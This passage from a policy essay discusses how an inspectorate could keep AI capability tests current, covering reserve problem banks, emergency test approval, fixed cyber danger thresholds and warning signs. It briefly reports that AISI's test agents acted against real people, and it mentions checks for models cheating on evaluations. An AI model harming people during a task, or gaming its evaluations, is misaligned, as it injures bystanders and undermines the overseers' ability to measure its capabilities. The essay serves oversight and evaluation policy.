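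Epoch AI has tried keeping a reserve of test problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems that OpenAI had seen and 55 per cent of those it had not. The difference was not statistically significant, and training on the shared problems would have produced the opposite pattern. The reserve was therefore useful for detecting leaks, but it did not prevent saturation, because a reserve of similar difficulty becomes too easy at the same time as the main test.

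If the four-month doubling rate holds, reserve tasks would have to be 64 times as long as today's to stay hard enough through a year of certification and a year of use. Starting from 16 hours, that is 1,024 hours. To measure how long such a task takes, an expert would have to spend about six months doing it, which would cost about $100,000 per attempt at $100 an hour. Even now, AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, and the longest of those takes 12 hours. At the seven-month rate, tasks would need to be only 172 hours long, but that is still more than four working weeks per attempt.

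Emergency approval has not been tried for this purpose. After both parties carry out a shortened security check on a new test, they could admit it for 90 days. During that time, a high score could stop a state from deploying the model more widely, but it would not establish a breach until the test had passed full certification.

A state whose model is too capable for the current tests to measure well has no reason to hurry the approval of better ones, so the procedure for updating the tests should start automatically. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend automatic triggers for inspections for a similar reason, noting that states have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful patron. The trigger for updating the tests could be a model that solves nine-tenths of the hardest tasks.

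The main danger of emergency approval is that a hurried test could fail badly. Britain's AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its agents acted against real people in July 2026. It resumed most of its work only around 1 October, after it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An inspectorate that saved a few months on approval could lose them to a similar pause.

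The agreement could also have models tested against a fixed danger threshold. The tests would then not have to keep up with the frontier, because they would only have to show whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Developers already use such thresholds. Under OpenAI's rules, a model's cybersecurity skills are "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

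That announcement also shows that such a definition is hard to apply. Zero Energy matches much of the second condition, since the models received only a goal and invented their own techniques against a hardened network. But nobody was defending the network, and Help Net Security reports that the institute had turned off one of Windows's security features for technical reasons. An inspected state could argue that the network was not really hardened. The parties would need to agree on specific test networks and update them as real defences improve.

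Fixed thresholds do not make up for weak evaluators or outdated harnesses. A model might fail a good threshold test because the inspectorate used last year's tools or too small a budget. Still, thresholds with modular certification look best, because the parties could keep the limit stable while replacing the tools for testing it. Reserve banks would help detect leaks, and emergency approval should remain rare.

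### Signs that the inspectorate has fallen behind

An inspectorate could watch for the following signs, several of which have already appeared at existing testers:

- **The best models solve nearly all the hardest tasks.** In AISI's narrow suite, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time.
- **The uncertainty extends beyond the longest tasks.** An interval from 5 to 66 hours cannot tell the parties whether a model is above a limit of 20.
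- **Forecasts keep being too low.** In January 2026 Cotra made a median forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, when the estimate had already reached about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts much too conservative. An inspectorate could record how long it expects each test to last and compare this with what happens.
- **Blind human reviewers find more that the evaluator missed.** If the miss rate rises with each generation of target models, the evaluator is probably becoming too weak.
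- **Models go untested.** METR's runs for one model should take about a day in theory, but failures, repairs and checks for cheating stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. Its results page lists several major models that it had not measured.

Governments may ignore such signs if replacing a test is inconvenient, so each approval should have an expiry date. Six months would fit the faster doubling time, and the parties could renew a test if models still scored well below its maximum. After the expiry date, the inspectorate could still use the test to report that a model had exceeded a limit, because the model would still have demonstrated the skill, but it could no longer use the test to clear a model.
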